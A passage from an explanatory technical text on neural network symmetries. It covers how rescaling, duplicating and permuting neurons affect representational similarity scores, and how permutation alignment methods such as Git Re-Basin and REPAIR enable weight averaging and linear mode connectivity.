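copies. The neurons use GELU, so they have no rescaling symmetry. Each head, however, allows two invertible 64 × 64 matrices, one for its queries and keys and one for its values, which contribute

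2 × 12 × 12 × 64² = 1,179,648

dimensions. Rotations of the residual stream add fewer. Because of LayerNorm, they must leave the vector of all ones in place, so they act on a space of 767 dimensions, as van Nierop explains in *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024). A rotation has one free angle for each pair of axes, which gives 767 × 766 / 2 = 293,761 more dimensions. The total is 1,473,409, or 1.2 percent of the weights. (Van Nierop gives 1.3 percent, having divided by an older figure of 117 million weights.)

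GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so using all the rotations generally requires storing the unembedding separately. This raises the number of weights to 163 million, and the continuous freedom is then 0.90 percent of the weights. If the matrices stay tied and we leave the rotations out, it is 0.95 percent.

These counts leave out some smaller redundancies. In each layer, the key bias, the value bias, and the gains and shifts of two LayerNorms are redundant. These six vectors of 768 numbers add 55,296 dimensions across all layers. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) likewise builds its symmetry group for a transformer block from head permutations, neuron permutations and the maps inside heads, and notes that this group does not cover every symmetry.

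The continuous share tends to fall as models grow. A head of width k in a stream of width d has 4dk weights and 2k² free dimensions, a ratio of k/2d. This ratio is about 4 percent in GPT-2 small, and it shrinks when the stream gets wider and the heads don't. For whole models, Van Nierop calculates 0.7 percent for GPT-2 XL and 0.3 percent for the 65-billion-weight LLaMA. The LLaMA figure is too high because it leaves out the limits that rotary position embeddings place on queries and keys. Correcting for this lowers the number of free dimensions from 201 million to about 118 million, or 0.2 percent.

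GPT-2 small has 10¹¹²⁶⁸⁰ copies that compute the same function, but the continuous weight changes that preserve that function span only about one percent of the dimensions of weight space. Singling out one copy takes about 374,000 bits, which is only 0.003 bits per weight.

A small share of the weights can still have a large effect on the activations. The digit classifier's 1,024 rescaling directions include one for every hidden neuron, so they can change how much each neuron contributes to any comparison between inputs.

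### What each symmetry does to a similarity score

Let H be the table of a layer's activations, with one row per neuron and one column per probe input. The representational similarity matrix is HᵀH. If we permute the neurons, or rotate the activations by any orthogonal matrix G, it stays the same:

(GH)ᵀ(GH) = HᵀGᵀGH = HᵀH.

Rescaling the neurons by a diagonal matrix D gives HᵀD²H instead. The effect is easier to see if we write the similarity matrix as a sum over neurons. If vⱼ lists neuron j's responses to the probe inputs, then

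HᵀH = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₙvₙᵀ.

Permutation only reorders this sum, but multiplying one neuron's activation by 10 multiplies its term by 100.

Researchers usually reduce two similarity matrices to a single score, such as the Pearson correlation between their entries above the diagonal or linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). Linear CKA subtracts each neuron's average response, recomputes both matrices and takes the cosine between them, treating each as a long vector. Both scores depend on the activations only through the similarity matrix, and neither changes if we multiply a whole layer by the same number. Linear regression can instead predict one layer's activations from another's. Ordinary least squares can undo any invertible linear change in the coordinates of the layer it predicts from, so rescaling that layer's neurons by different amounts doesn't change the quality of the fit either.

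| Change to a layer | Similarity matrix | Correlation of similarity matrices; linear CKA | Regression that predicts from this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuting neurons | same | same | same |
| Flipping the signs of tanh neurons | same | same | same |
| Rotating the residual stream | same | same | same |
| Multiplying every neuron by c | multiplied by c² | same | same |
| Multiplying neurons by different amounts | changes | changes | same |
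| Applying an invertible map to a head's queries, keys or values | changes | changes | same |
| Duplicating some of the neurons | changes | changes | same |
| Adding neurons with zero outgoing weights | changes | changes | can improve |

(A "changes" entry describes the general case, since particular values can leave a score where it was.)

In an attention head, similarities among queries are arbitrary, but the inner products of queries with keys are not, because they determine the attention weights. For example, the queries (1, 2) and (2, −1) have inner product 0. An invertible map that adds the first coordinate to the second turns them into (1, 3) and (2, 1), whose inner product is 5, and a compensating change to the keys keeps the head's function the same.

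### Three operations on features

Theiss and colleagues work out how far these changes can go in networks with one hidden layer. They use "symmetry" more broadly than this reference does, to include changes that only networks with redundant neurons allow. We can split a neuron into copies, add a group of neurons whose contributions cancel, or exploit the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. A neuron's responses to the probe inputs form a row of H, which they call a feature. They prove that all of these changes, apart from reordering the rows, act on H through three operations and their inverses:

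- Addition puts in a new feature, which adds a term to the similarity matrix.
- Duplication repeats a feature and shares its outgoing weights among the copies. With three copies, the feature's term counts three times.
- Scaling multiplies a feature by a nonzero number c, and its term by c².

The function does impose one restriction. ReLU(z) equals ½|z| + ½z, and only the first part produces a crease. Several neurons can share a crease, including neurons that are active on opposite sides of it. For each crease q, add up the outgoing weights aⱼ of these neurons, each multiplied by the length of its incoming weight vector wⱼ (with the bias as an extra entry):

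β_q = Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ aⱼ.

This vector measures how sharply the function bends at the crease. If it is zero, the bends cancel and the crease is not needed. Otherwise, the crease is essential, and every equivalent network must keep at least one neuron there. Two ReLU networks are equivalent under the changes that Theiss and colleagues allow exactly when they have the same β_q at every crease and the same remaining linear function.

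The similarity matrix therefore splits into two parts:

HᵀH = Σ γ_ℓ f_ℓf_ℓᵀ + Σ γ_k u_ku_kᵀ.

The essential part's features f_ℓ come from neurons on essential creases, and the auxiliary part's features u_k come from all other neurons. Rescaling can give the coefficients γ any positive values without making the network wider. The function therefore determines where the essential neurons have their creases but not how heavily each one is weighted, and it hardly restricts what the other neurons respond to.

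### An example with exclusive-or

To see which solutions training finds, Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on exclusive-or, using the four inputs (±1, ±1). Of these, 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹². After accounting for order and scale, the successful networks fell into six types, which form two families of three. One family depends only on x₂ − x₁ and the other only on x₁ + x₂. Here is one network from each family, rescaled so that the outputs are 1 for true and −1 for false:

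f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 2) + 1

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1.

They agree on the four training inputs but compute different functions. At (0, 0), for instance, f is −1 and g is 1.

We can add a third neuron to the network for f that computes ReLU(3(x₁ + x₂ + 2)), a scaled copy of a neuron in g. If its outgoing weight is zero, the network still computes f. The table shows the similarity between each pair of inputs.

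| Pair of inputs | f | g | f with the extra neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 8 | 72 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 80 |

The correlation between the columns for f and g is −0.03. Adding the extra neuron raises it to 0.99, or to 0.69 if the neuron has a factor of 1 instead of 3. The geometry can thus differ greatly between networks that compute the same function and be nearly the same in networks that compute different functions. Theiss and colleagues use a similar construction and also duplicate the added neuron.

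The two families came from training, but we added the extra neuron in the third column by hand. The experiment gives no evidence that gradient descent would produce a large neuron with no effect on the output.

### How the range of similarity scores grows with width

A researcher might compare a network's similarity matrix with a fixed reference, such as one from another network or from brain recordings. Networks that compute the same function as the original have a range of correlations with that reference. Theiss and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks this range gets strictly wider with every added neuron until it reaches a limit at a finite number of neurons.

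The limits on the similarity score depend on the activation function, the probe inputs and the reference, but not on the function the network computes. This is because we can shrink the activations of all the essential neurons towards zero and enlarge their outgoing weights to compensate. The similarity matrix then depends almost entirely on the auxiliary neurons, which we can choose freely. A network that recognises digits and one that recognises faces can therefore approach the same highest and lowest scores if these three things are the same and both networks have enough auxiliary neurons.

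For some sets of probe inputs, the range is as wide as possible, with correlations arbitrarily close to both 1 and −1 for every reference. This is guaranteed when the P probe inputs, each with an extra entry of 1, are linearly independent. That can hold only if P is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, and typical inputs then satisfy it. With 784-pixel images, up to 785 probe inputs could meet the condition.

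When it holds, we can choose a ReLU neuron's incoming weights to give any pattern of non-negative responses to the probes. In particular, a neuron can respond equally to two inputs and not at all to the others, which raises the similarity of that pair alone. With one such neuron per pair, we can add any desired pattern of similarities. Correlation ignores a constant added to every entry, so we can let the least similar pair have similarity zero, and it needs no neuron. That leaves

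P(P − 1)/2 − 1

extra neurons. For 100 probe inputs this is 100 × 99/2 − 1 = 4,949 neurons above the smallest width that can compute the function. For 20 probes it is 189.

Fewer neurons are enough if the reference comes from a ReLU network run on the same probe inputs. We can copy that network's hidden neurons, give them zero outgoing weights and scale up their activations. Matching a reference network with 512 hidden neurons therefore takes at most 512 spare neurons, even if the probes fail the rank condition. The exclusive-or example works this way, since its four inputs have only two dimensions.

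When the probes fail the condition, some references cannot be matched. Suppose the probes are −1, 0 and 1, and the reference makes the outer two similar to each other but not to the middle one. A ReLU neuron that is active at both −1 and 1 is also active at 0, where its response is the average of the other two, so the similarity of the outer pair is at most the average of the other two similarities. As a result, no ReLU network with one hidden layer, of any width, can have a positive correlation with this reference.

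The growth theorem covers ReLU and other activation functions for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. GELU networks still allow adding and duplicating neurons, but duplication can only multiply a feature's term by whole numbers, so making one feature dominate takes many more neurons.

### Choosing the smallest weights

Theiss and colleagues also show how to recover a definite geometry by choosing, among all equivalent networks of a given width, one with the smallest sum of squared weights and hidden biases. As with weight decay, a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights a contributes at least 2‖w‖‖a‖ to this sum, and exactly that much when it is balanced. If several neurons share a crease, their products ‖w‖‖a‖ add up to at least ‖β_q‖, with equality when their outgoing weights all point the same way. The network's total is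 therefore at least 2Σ‖β_q‖.

A network that reaches this minimum has no auxiliary features left. If each crease has neurons active on only one side, its similarity matrix is

Σ ‖β_q‖ f_qf_qᵀ,

where f_q contains the responses of a neuron at crease q whose incoming weight vector has length 1. The size of β_q, which measures how much the function bends at a crease, now also determines how much that feature counts in the geometry. A wider network gives the same result, because the extra neurons either share the work of existing ones or have zero weights.

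The geometry is unique only under certain conditions. One is that some network of the given width reaches the lower bound. This condition fails for f(x) = x, which a ReLU network can compute as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where the bends cancel. The function has no essential creases, so the bound is zero, but a network whose weights are all zero cannot compute x.

The other condition concerns which side of each crease the neurons are active on. Each essential crease has a matrix, the product of the column β_q and the row of the crease's length-1 incoming weights and bias. If these matrices are linearly independent, the function determines how much of each crease comes from neurons active on each side, and all the smallest-norm networks have the same similarity matrix. All six types of exclusive-or solution meet this condition.

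The tent function, which rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, does not pass it. We can write it in two ways:

ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

= ReLU(1 − x) − 2 ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x − 1).

After balancing, both versions have the smallest possible norm, 4 + 4√2. But at x = 2, all three neurons are active in the first version and none are active in the second, so their similarity matrices differ. At this norm, networks with three, four or five neurons can have only these two geometries, while networks with six or more can also mix them in any proportion.

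With d inputs and m outputs, each matrix has m(d + 1) entries, so at most m(d + 1) essential creases can satisfy the independence condition. That limit is 7,850 for the digit task but only two for a function with one input and one output, so the tent function, which has three creases, fails the condition. The condition is sufficient for a unique geometry but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still have one.

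Weight decay is a reason to expect something like this selection in practice. At a global minimum of the loss plus a penalty on all these weights, no equivalent network of the same width can have a smaller norm, because that network would have the same loss and a smaller penalty. The slow balancing of incoming and outgoing norms suggests that real training may stop well before that point, and it may also end at a local minimum.

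### Linear networks and the effect of noise

Braun and colleagues had already proved a version of this result for linear networks with one hidden layer. Their version needs no condition like the one on creases, even though a fixed function leaves more freedom in the weights of a linear network than in those of a ReLU network.

Suppose the network computes the least-squares solution to its task, and write that solution as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of V are the input directions the task uses, and the diagonal matrix S gives the factor by which the function stretches each one. For inputs X, the smallest-weight networks have the similarity matrix

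XᵀVSVᵀX.

The similarities between the outputs follow the same formula with S² in place of S, so the hidden layer is halfway between input and output. If the function stretches one direction by 4 and another by 1, the two count equally toward similarity in the input, but the second counts a quarter as much as the first in the hidden layer and a sixteenth as much in the output.

Without such a rule, the hidden activations can be arranged in almost any way. Braun and colleagues gave a network random codes for a set of items and trained it to report each item's place in a hierarchy. They then found weights that solve the task perfectly and arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. This network's similarity matrix had plenty of structure, but that structure didn't reflect the hierarchy.

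In one experiment, the weights drifted at random among solutions of the same task. A linear decoder trained on the original hidden activations soon stopped working, although the network's outputs on the task stayed the same. How well regression predicted one network's activations from another's depended more on which kind of solution the networks used than on whether they computed the same function. Regression ignores invertible changes of coordinates, but it can't recover information that a small-norm network has discarded because the task doesn't require it.

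Braun and colleagues then asked what would favour the smaller, more constrained solutions. Good generalisation doesn't, because the error on new data depends only on the product W₂W₁. Nor does robustness to noise in the inputs. Independent noise of variance s² in each input adds

(s²/2)‖W₂W₁‖²

to the expected loss, which again depends only on the product.

Noise in the weights is different. An error in W₁ reaches the output through W₂, and an error in W₂ acts on the hidden activations W₁X. With suitably scaled noise, the increase in expected loss that depends on the choice of solution is proportional to

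‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖².

The one-neuron linear network from earlier computes 6x with weights (w₁, w₂) = (2, 3) or (0.02, 300). At an input of 1, an error of 0.01 in w₁ changes the output by 0.03 with the first pair and by 3 with the second. An error of 0.01 in the input changes the output by 0.06 with either pair.

The networks most robust to weight noise minimise the size of their activations plus the size of their outgoing weights. In linear networks, this rule gives a unique similarity matrix, as minimising the weights does, but the two matrices generally differ. In the hierarchy task, the similarities reflected the hierarchy under both rules, but under the smallest-weight rule they also reflected the random input codes. The two rules are equivalent when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

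For ReLU networks, minimising activations can fail to select any network. Theiss and colleagues give the example ReLU(x − 2) with the probe inputs −1, 0 and 1. The neuron outputs zero on all three, so we can keep enlarging its incoming weights and shrinking its outgoing weight, which brings the objective closer to zero without ever reaching it.

To test the effect of noise in nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues trained eight ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on the MNIST digits, starting from small weights. They then rescaled neurons, duplicated them, or added new ones with zero outgoing weights. All three changes preserve the function exactly, and none affected robustness to input noise. But when noise was added to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. Duplication did the least harm because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

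A separate demonstration reshaped the network's activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. The only constraint was that the predicted digit stay the same for every training image, which is much weaker than keeping the function fixed. The rescaled and expanded networks are better evidence about a fixed function, and their similarity matrices also lost the structure of the task.

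### Whether a shared task explains similar representations

Separately trained networks often develop similar representations, sometimes even when their architectures or tasks differ. One proposed explanation, which Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle, is that hard tasks have few solutions, so networks that solve them must resemble one another. Theiss and colleagues reply that a hard task may restrict which functions a network can compute but not the geometry of its representations. Larger networks have more room for redundant neurons, and developers usually make networks larger as tasks become harder, so the range of possible geometries need not shrink.

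This is a strong objection to the claim that the task alone explains the similarity, but it does not show that the similarity is a coincidence. If equivalent networks could have almost any geometry, and training keeps producing similar ones, then training must favour some geometries over others. A preference for small weights or for robustness to errors in the weights would have this effect. Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures may explain similarities among artificial networks and between networks and brains. But their experiments test only whether particular solutions tolerate noise, not whether noise produced the similarities other researchers have observed.

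Networks trained on the same task also don't necessarily compute the same function. In the exclusive-or experiment, training alone, without neurons added by hand, produced two families of networks with nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. The networks fit the same four examples but give different outputs for other inputs. A low similarity score between two networks trained on the same data could therefore reflect different functions, different scales or redundant neurons, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

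For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a researcher can remove some of this ambiguity before making a comparison. If no two neurons share a crease, the researcher only needs to delete neurons with zero outgoing weights and rescale each remaining neuron until its incoming and outgoing norms are equal. The network then has the smallest norm possible for its function, and its similarity matrix weights each neuron by its contribution to that function.

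Deeper networks have at least as much freedom in every hidden layer, because we can rescale, duplicate or add neurons there too. The rank condition then applies to the activations that enter the layer instead of the original inputs. The uniqueness result is harder to extend. Its proof assumes each weight belongs to only one hidden neuron, but a weight between two hidden layers is outgoing for one neuron and incoming for another, so neurons can't be balanced one at a time.

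## Aligning independently trained networks by permuting their neurons

A network with one input and two ReLU neurons can compute

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

A network with two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases computes |x| if its incoming weights are (1, −1) and its outgoing weights are (1, 1). Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to (−1, 1) but doesn't change the function. The average of the two weight settings, however, has incoming weights (0, 0), so it outputs zero for every input. A fraction t of the way from one setting to the other, the network computes |1 − 2t| |x|, so the V-shaped graph flattens until the midpoint and then steepens again.

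Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks may fail because their neurons are in different orders. If this is the main obstacle, permuting one network's neurons to match the other's should remove it.

### Loss barriers and linear mode connectivity

Let θ_A and θ_B be two weight settings, and let θₜ = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B be the point a fraction t of the way between them. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the loss barrier as

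B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of { L(θₜ) − [(1 − t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B)] },

where L is the loss or the error rate. Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if

B(θ_A, θ_B) ≈ 0.

A "mode" is a minimum that training reaches. In the example above, with inputs 1 and −1 and mean squared error, the loss is (1 − |1 − 2t|)². It is 0 at both ends and 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1.

The barrier is never negative, because the expression in braces is zero at t = 0. A barrier of zero can therefore mean that the loss stays flat along the line or that it dips. Some papers evaluate the expression only at the midpoint, where it can be negative.

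*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "linear mode connectivity". Its barrier formula subtracts the plain average of the two end losses. If the loss rises steadily from 0.1 at one end to 0.3 at the other, that formula gives a barrier of 0.1, while the formula above gives zero.

Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of one network on the same images in different random orders, then measured the error along the straight line between their weights. They counted the copies as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points. Copies that shared only their random starting weights were connected in a small network for MNIST digits, but in every larger image classifier the error between them rose to the level of random guessing. The copies were connected if they also shared the first 3 percent of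 training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, or the first 20 percent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Giving the ResNet-20 copies a full-length training run after the split made no difference, so the effect isn't due to the copies having less time to drift apart.

For fully independent runs, which share no training, *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists permuting neurons as the only other known way to obtain a connected pair.

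### The conjecture

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the neurons of most solutions found by SGD can be permuted so that no barrier remains between any two of those solutions. They left out rescaling, arguing that SGD tends to balance a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights but is equally likely to produce any order of the neurons.

Their formal version applies to networks above some minimum width. It states that there is a set S of weight settings, and a rule Q that picks a permutation for each member of S, such that

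B(Q(θ₁)θ₁, θ₂) ≈ 0 for all θ₁ and θ₂ in S,

and that an SGD solution lies in S with high probability. Here Q(θ₁)θ₁ is the permuted copy of θ₁.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that, because this version permutes only one of the two networks, a path of two straight low-loss segments would connect any two solutions without permuting either one. Since θ₂ can be θ₁ itself, the loss stays low on the line from θ₁ to its own permuted copy, and it also stays low on the line from that copy to any other solution. The informal version doesn't seem to imply that such a path exists.

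Most experiments test a weaker property, which the same paper calls weak linear connectivity modulo permutation. It holds if, for each pair of networks, some permutation of one network's neurons removes the barrier between the two. The permutation can depend on the pair, so success with many separate pairs doesn't show that one choice of permutations would remove the barriers between all the networks at once.

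Entezari and colleagues gave three kinds of evidence. The first is a theorem about untrained networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons and d inputs. With high probability, two such networks with random weights can be permuted so that the interpolated network's output is close to the interpolation of their outputs. The difference is of order

h^(−1/(2d + 4)),

ignoring logarithmic factors. This shrinks extremely slowly for images. With 784 pixels the exponent is −1/1572, so halving the bound takes about 10⁴⁷³ times as many neurons. The theorem shows how width could help, but it gives no useful guarantee for networks of realistic size. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) cites a later proof, from 2024, that covers trained networks with one very wide hidden layer.

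The second kind of evidence comes from searching for permutations directly. Checking every permutation is practical only up to about 16 neurons, which have 2 × 10¹³ orderings. For larger networks the researchers used simulated annealing, which tries random changes and tends to keep those that lower the error of the averaged network. It removed the barrier on MNIST for fully connected networks with one, two and four hidden layers, but didn't find useful permutations for deep convolutional or residual networks. Without permutation, the barrier for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was 0.90 in training error, which is as bad as guessing among ten classes.

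The third kind is indirect. Entezari and colleagues made copies of one trained network by randomly permuting its neurons. These copies satisfy the conjecture by construction, because undoing the permutations makes them identical. The barriers between the copies closely resembled those between independently trained networks. Both rose and then fell as shallow networks got wider, and both grew quickly with depth. The comparison used more than 3,000 trained networks.

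Ainsworth and colleagues object that we would also see this resemblance if the conjecture were false. Independent solutions could differ in ways that no permutation removes and still have barriers about as high as those between scrambled copies. The direct search is better evidence, but it succeeded only on easy tasks with shallow networks.

### Matching neurons layer by layer

An earlier paper, *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (Singh and Jaggi, 2019), had already gone further with deep networks. Its method gives each neuron in a layer an equal share of mass, then moves the mass from one network's neurons to the other's. It chooses the plan that minimizes the average difference, weighted by the mass moved, between the matched neurons' incoming weights or activations. The plan can split one neuron's mass among several neurons, so the method also works for layers of different widths. It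 goes through the layers once, starting at the input, and averages the weights after aligning each layer.

Averaging the weights of two VGG11 networks, each about 90 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, gave a network with 17 percent accuracy. Aligning their neurons with optimal transport before averaging raised this to 86 percent. For two ResNet18 networks with 93 percent accuracy, it raised the result from 18 to 77 percent. Further training brought the fused ResNet18 to 93.8 percent, nearly the 93.9 percent reached by averaging the two networks' outputs.

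*Git Re-Basin*, by Ainsworth and colleagues, presents three methods for aligning two trained networks, A and B, that have the same architecture. Each method returns a permutation matrix Pₗ for each hidden layer of B. Applying these matrices makes B's weights line up better with A's without changing B's function.

**Activation matching** also needs training data. It runs both networks on the same examples and records the vectors aᵢ and bᵢ that a given layer produces for example i in A and in B. It then chooses the permutation P that minimises

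Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − Pbᵢ‖².

Permuting bᵢ doesn't change its length, so minimising this sum is the same as maximising Σᵢ aᵢ · Pbᵢ. We can do this using a table with a row for each neuron in A and a column for each neuron in B. Each entry is the product of the two neurons' activations, summed over all examples. The task is to pick one entry from each row and each column so that their total is as large as possible.

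This is a linear assignment problem. Taking the best pair first doesn't always solve it. In a score matrix with rows (9, 8) and (7, 1), starting with the 9 forces us to take the 1, for a total of 10, while 8 and 7 add up to 15. The Hungarian algorithm and its relatives find the best assignment quickly. The layers don't affect one another, so we can solve each one separately.

**Weight matching** uses only the weights. It looks for the permuted copy of B that is closest to A:

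minimise ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖²,

where π stands for all the layers' permutations together. If two weight settings are nearly equal, every network on the line between them should compute nearly the same function. As before, permuting doesn't change the length of θ_B, so we can maximise the inner product of the two settings instead. For a network with L weight matrices, leaving out biases, this inner product is

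⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨W_Lᴬ, W_LᴮP_{L−1}ᵀ⟩,

where ⟨X, Y⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Ainsworth and colleagues call this a sum of bilinear assignments problem.

With one hidden layer, the matching problem reduces to a single linear assignment. With two or more, the permutations of neighbouring layers occur in the same term, because the best partner for a neuron depends on how we have paired the neurons that feed it. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They also show that, assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time scheme can get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

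They therefore improve one layer at a time. If all permutations except Pₗ stay fixed, only two terms depend on Pₗ, and the task becomes a linear assignment problem with the table

Wₗᴬ Pₗ₋₁ (Wₗᴮ)ᵀ + (Wₗ₊₁ᴬ)ᵀ Pₗ₊₁ Wₗ₊₁ᴮ.

The first part compares the neurons' incoming weights, and the second part compares their outgoing weights. The algorithm starts with B's original order, visits the layers in random order, solves this problem for each, and repeats until nothing changes. It must stop because every change raises the inner product and there are finitely many permutations.

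It can stop too early, however. Suppose that two hidden layers have two neurons each, that the first and last weight matrices don't favour any pairing, and that the middle matrices are

W₂ᴬ = diag(2, 1) and W₂ᴮ = diag(1, 2).

In the original order, the inner product of W₂ᴬ and W₂ᴮ is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Swapping the neurons in both layers turns W₂ᴮ into W₂ᴬ and raises the inner product to 5. But swapping them in only one layer moves the nonzero entries off the diagonal, and the inner product falls to 0. The algorithm changes one layer at a time, so it keeps the original order and the inner product stays at 4.

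In practice, weight matching often does better than this example suggests. In a handful of tests, Ainsworth and colleagues scrambled a network's neurons with a known permutation, and the algorithm recovered that permutation exactly in three or four passes over the layers. On a single graphics processor, it took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 neurons, 33 seconds for ResNet50, and 194 seconds for a ResNet20 with 32 times the usual width.

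**Learned matching** trains the permutation to lower the loss of the averaged network:

minimise L(½(θ_A + π(θ_B))).

Permutations are discrete, so this loss has no gradient with respect to π. The method therefore keeps an extra set of weights, θ̃, that can vary continuously. At each step, weight matching finds the permuted copy of B nearest to θ̃. The method averages that copy with A, computes the loss on training data, and updates θ̃ using the gradient with respect to the permuted copy, a technique called a straight-through estimator. If θ̃ starts at A's weights, the first permutation is the one that weight matching alone would give. Learned matching produced the lowest barriers of the three methods, but usually not by much, and it takes far more computation.

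### Results and failures

On MNIST, all three methods reduced the barrier to zero for fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. After weight matching or learned matching, the averaged network had a lower test loss than either original.

Merging networks can lower the loss without raising accuracy. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST networks at once, the result had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the originals, but its accuracy was 98.3 percent, slightly below the originals' 98.5 to 98.7 percent. The merged network's predictions were less overconfident than those of the originals.

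On CIFAR-10, VGG16 and ResNet20 networks of the usual size still had clear barriers after weight matching. The barriers shrank as the networks got wider, and the ResNet20 barrier reached zero at 32 times the usual width. This was the first zero barrier between independently trained residual networks on a task harder than recognizing digits.

On ImageNet, permuting neurons lowered the barrier between two ResNet50 networks by 67 percent. The averaged network had 51 percent accuracy, well below the originals. Optimal-transport fusion, using the weights alone, reached 1.4 percent accuracy in the same test. Much of the difference comes from going through the layers repeatedly, since weight matching reached only about 7 percent with a single pass.

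Ainsworth and colleagues list several other failures:

- VGG networks on MNIST
- fully connected MNIST networks trained with SGD at too low a learning rate, or with Adam at too high a rate
- ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose design leaves relatively few permutation symmetries
- networks early in training

The last of these may be a failure to find the right permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues note that another group connected networks at their random starting weights using the permutation that matched them after training. A failed search can't refute the conjecture, because it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible permutations. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

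For very small networks we can check every permutation, and they give an example where none works. The inputs are points in the square with coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is positive if x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons, and both compute

−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂)

everywhere in the square, which is zero exactly where the label should be positive. Network A computes ReLU(−x₂) in its first layer and passes x₁ on by means of a neuron that is active throughout the square. Its second layer then computes ReLU(x₁). Network B does the two steps in the opposite order.

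There are four ways to permute B's neurons. For two of them, the average of A and B is a constant function that labels every point negative. For the other two, the average computes −ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which labels points positive where x₁ ≤ x₂. In all four cases, the average mislabels a quarter of the square.

Ainsworth and colleagues built these networks by hand, so the networks don't contradict a conjecture about SGD solutions. But they show that the conjecture can't follow from the architecture alone. If it is true, training must tend to find solutions that permutation can align.

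*Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) finds a much bigger drop in performance after merging than Ainsworth and colleagues reported. Its method of merging several networks in stages works considerably better than the original procedure for merging many at once.

### Variance collapse and REPAIR

Singh and Jaggi's fused ResNet18 lost 16 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Ainsworth and colleagues reported no barrier for wide ResNets on the same data. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) traces most of this difference to the networks' normalisation layers.

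They start with a neuron in the first hidden layer. Let X₁ and X₂ be its input before the activation function in the two aligned networks. The averaged network has (X₁ + X₂)/2 at that neuron. If X₁ and X₂ have the same variance and correlation ρ, then

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ½(1 + ρ) Var(X₁).

Perfectly matched neurons would have ρ = 1 and lose no variance. Jordan and colleagues found a typical correlation of about 0.4 after alignment, so the variance falls to 70 percent of its original value. The formula isn't exact for later layers, but the losses probably compound. If every layer kept 70 percent of the variance, about 3 percent would be left after ten layers.

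In an averaged network with 35 layers, the measured variance of the activations was almost zero by the end. In averaged VGG and ResNet50 networks, it fell by more than a factor of ten. The last layers then give nearly the same activations for every image, so the network can't tell the images apart.

REPAIR (short for "renormalizing permuted activations for interpolation repair") corrects each neuron or channel so that its mean and standard deviation are

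mean = (1 − t) mean₁ + t mean₂

standard deviation = (1 − t) sd₁ + t sd₂,

where the subscripts refer to the two original networks. To do this, the researchers insert temporary batch normalisation layers with these targets and run about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network to measure its own statistics. They can then absorb the corrections into the weights and remove the extra layers. The table shows accuracy at the midpoint between two aligned networks.

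| Networks | Data | Before REPAIR | After REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet20, 8 times the usual width, batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet20, 8 times the usual width, LayerNorm | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50, double width | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

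The original ResNet18 networks had 95.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so REPAIR nearly closed the gap. On ImageNet, a barrier of 20 percentage points remained for ResNet50 and 13 for the double-width version.

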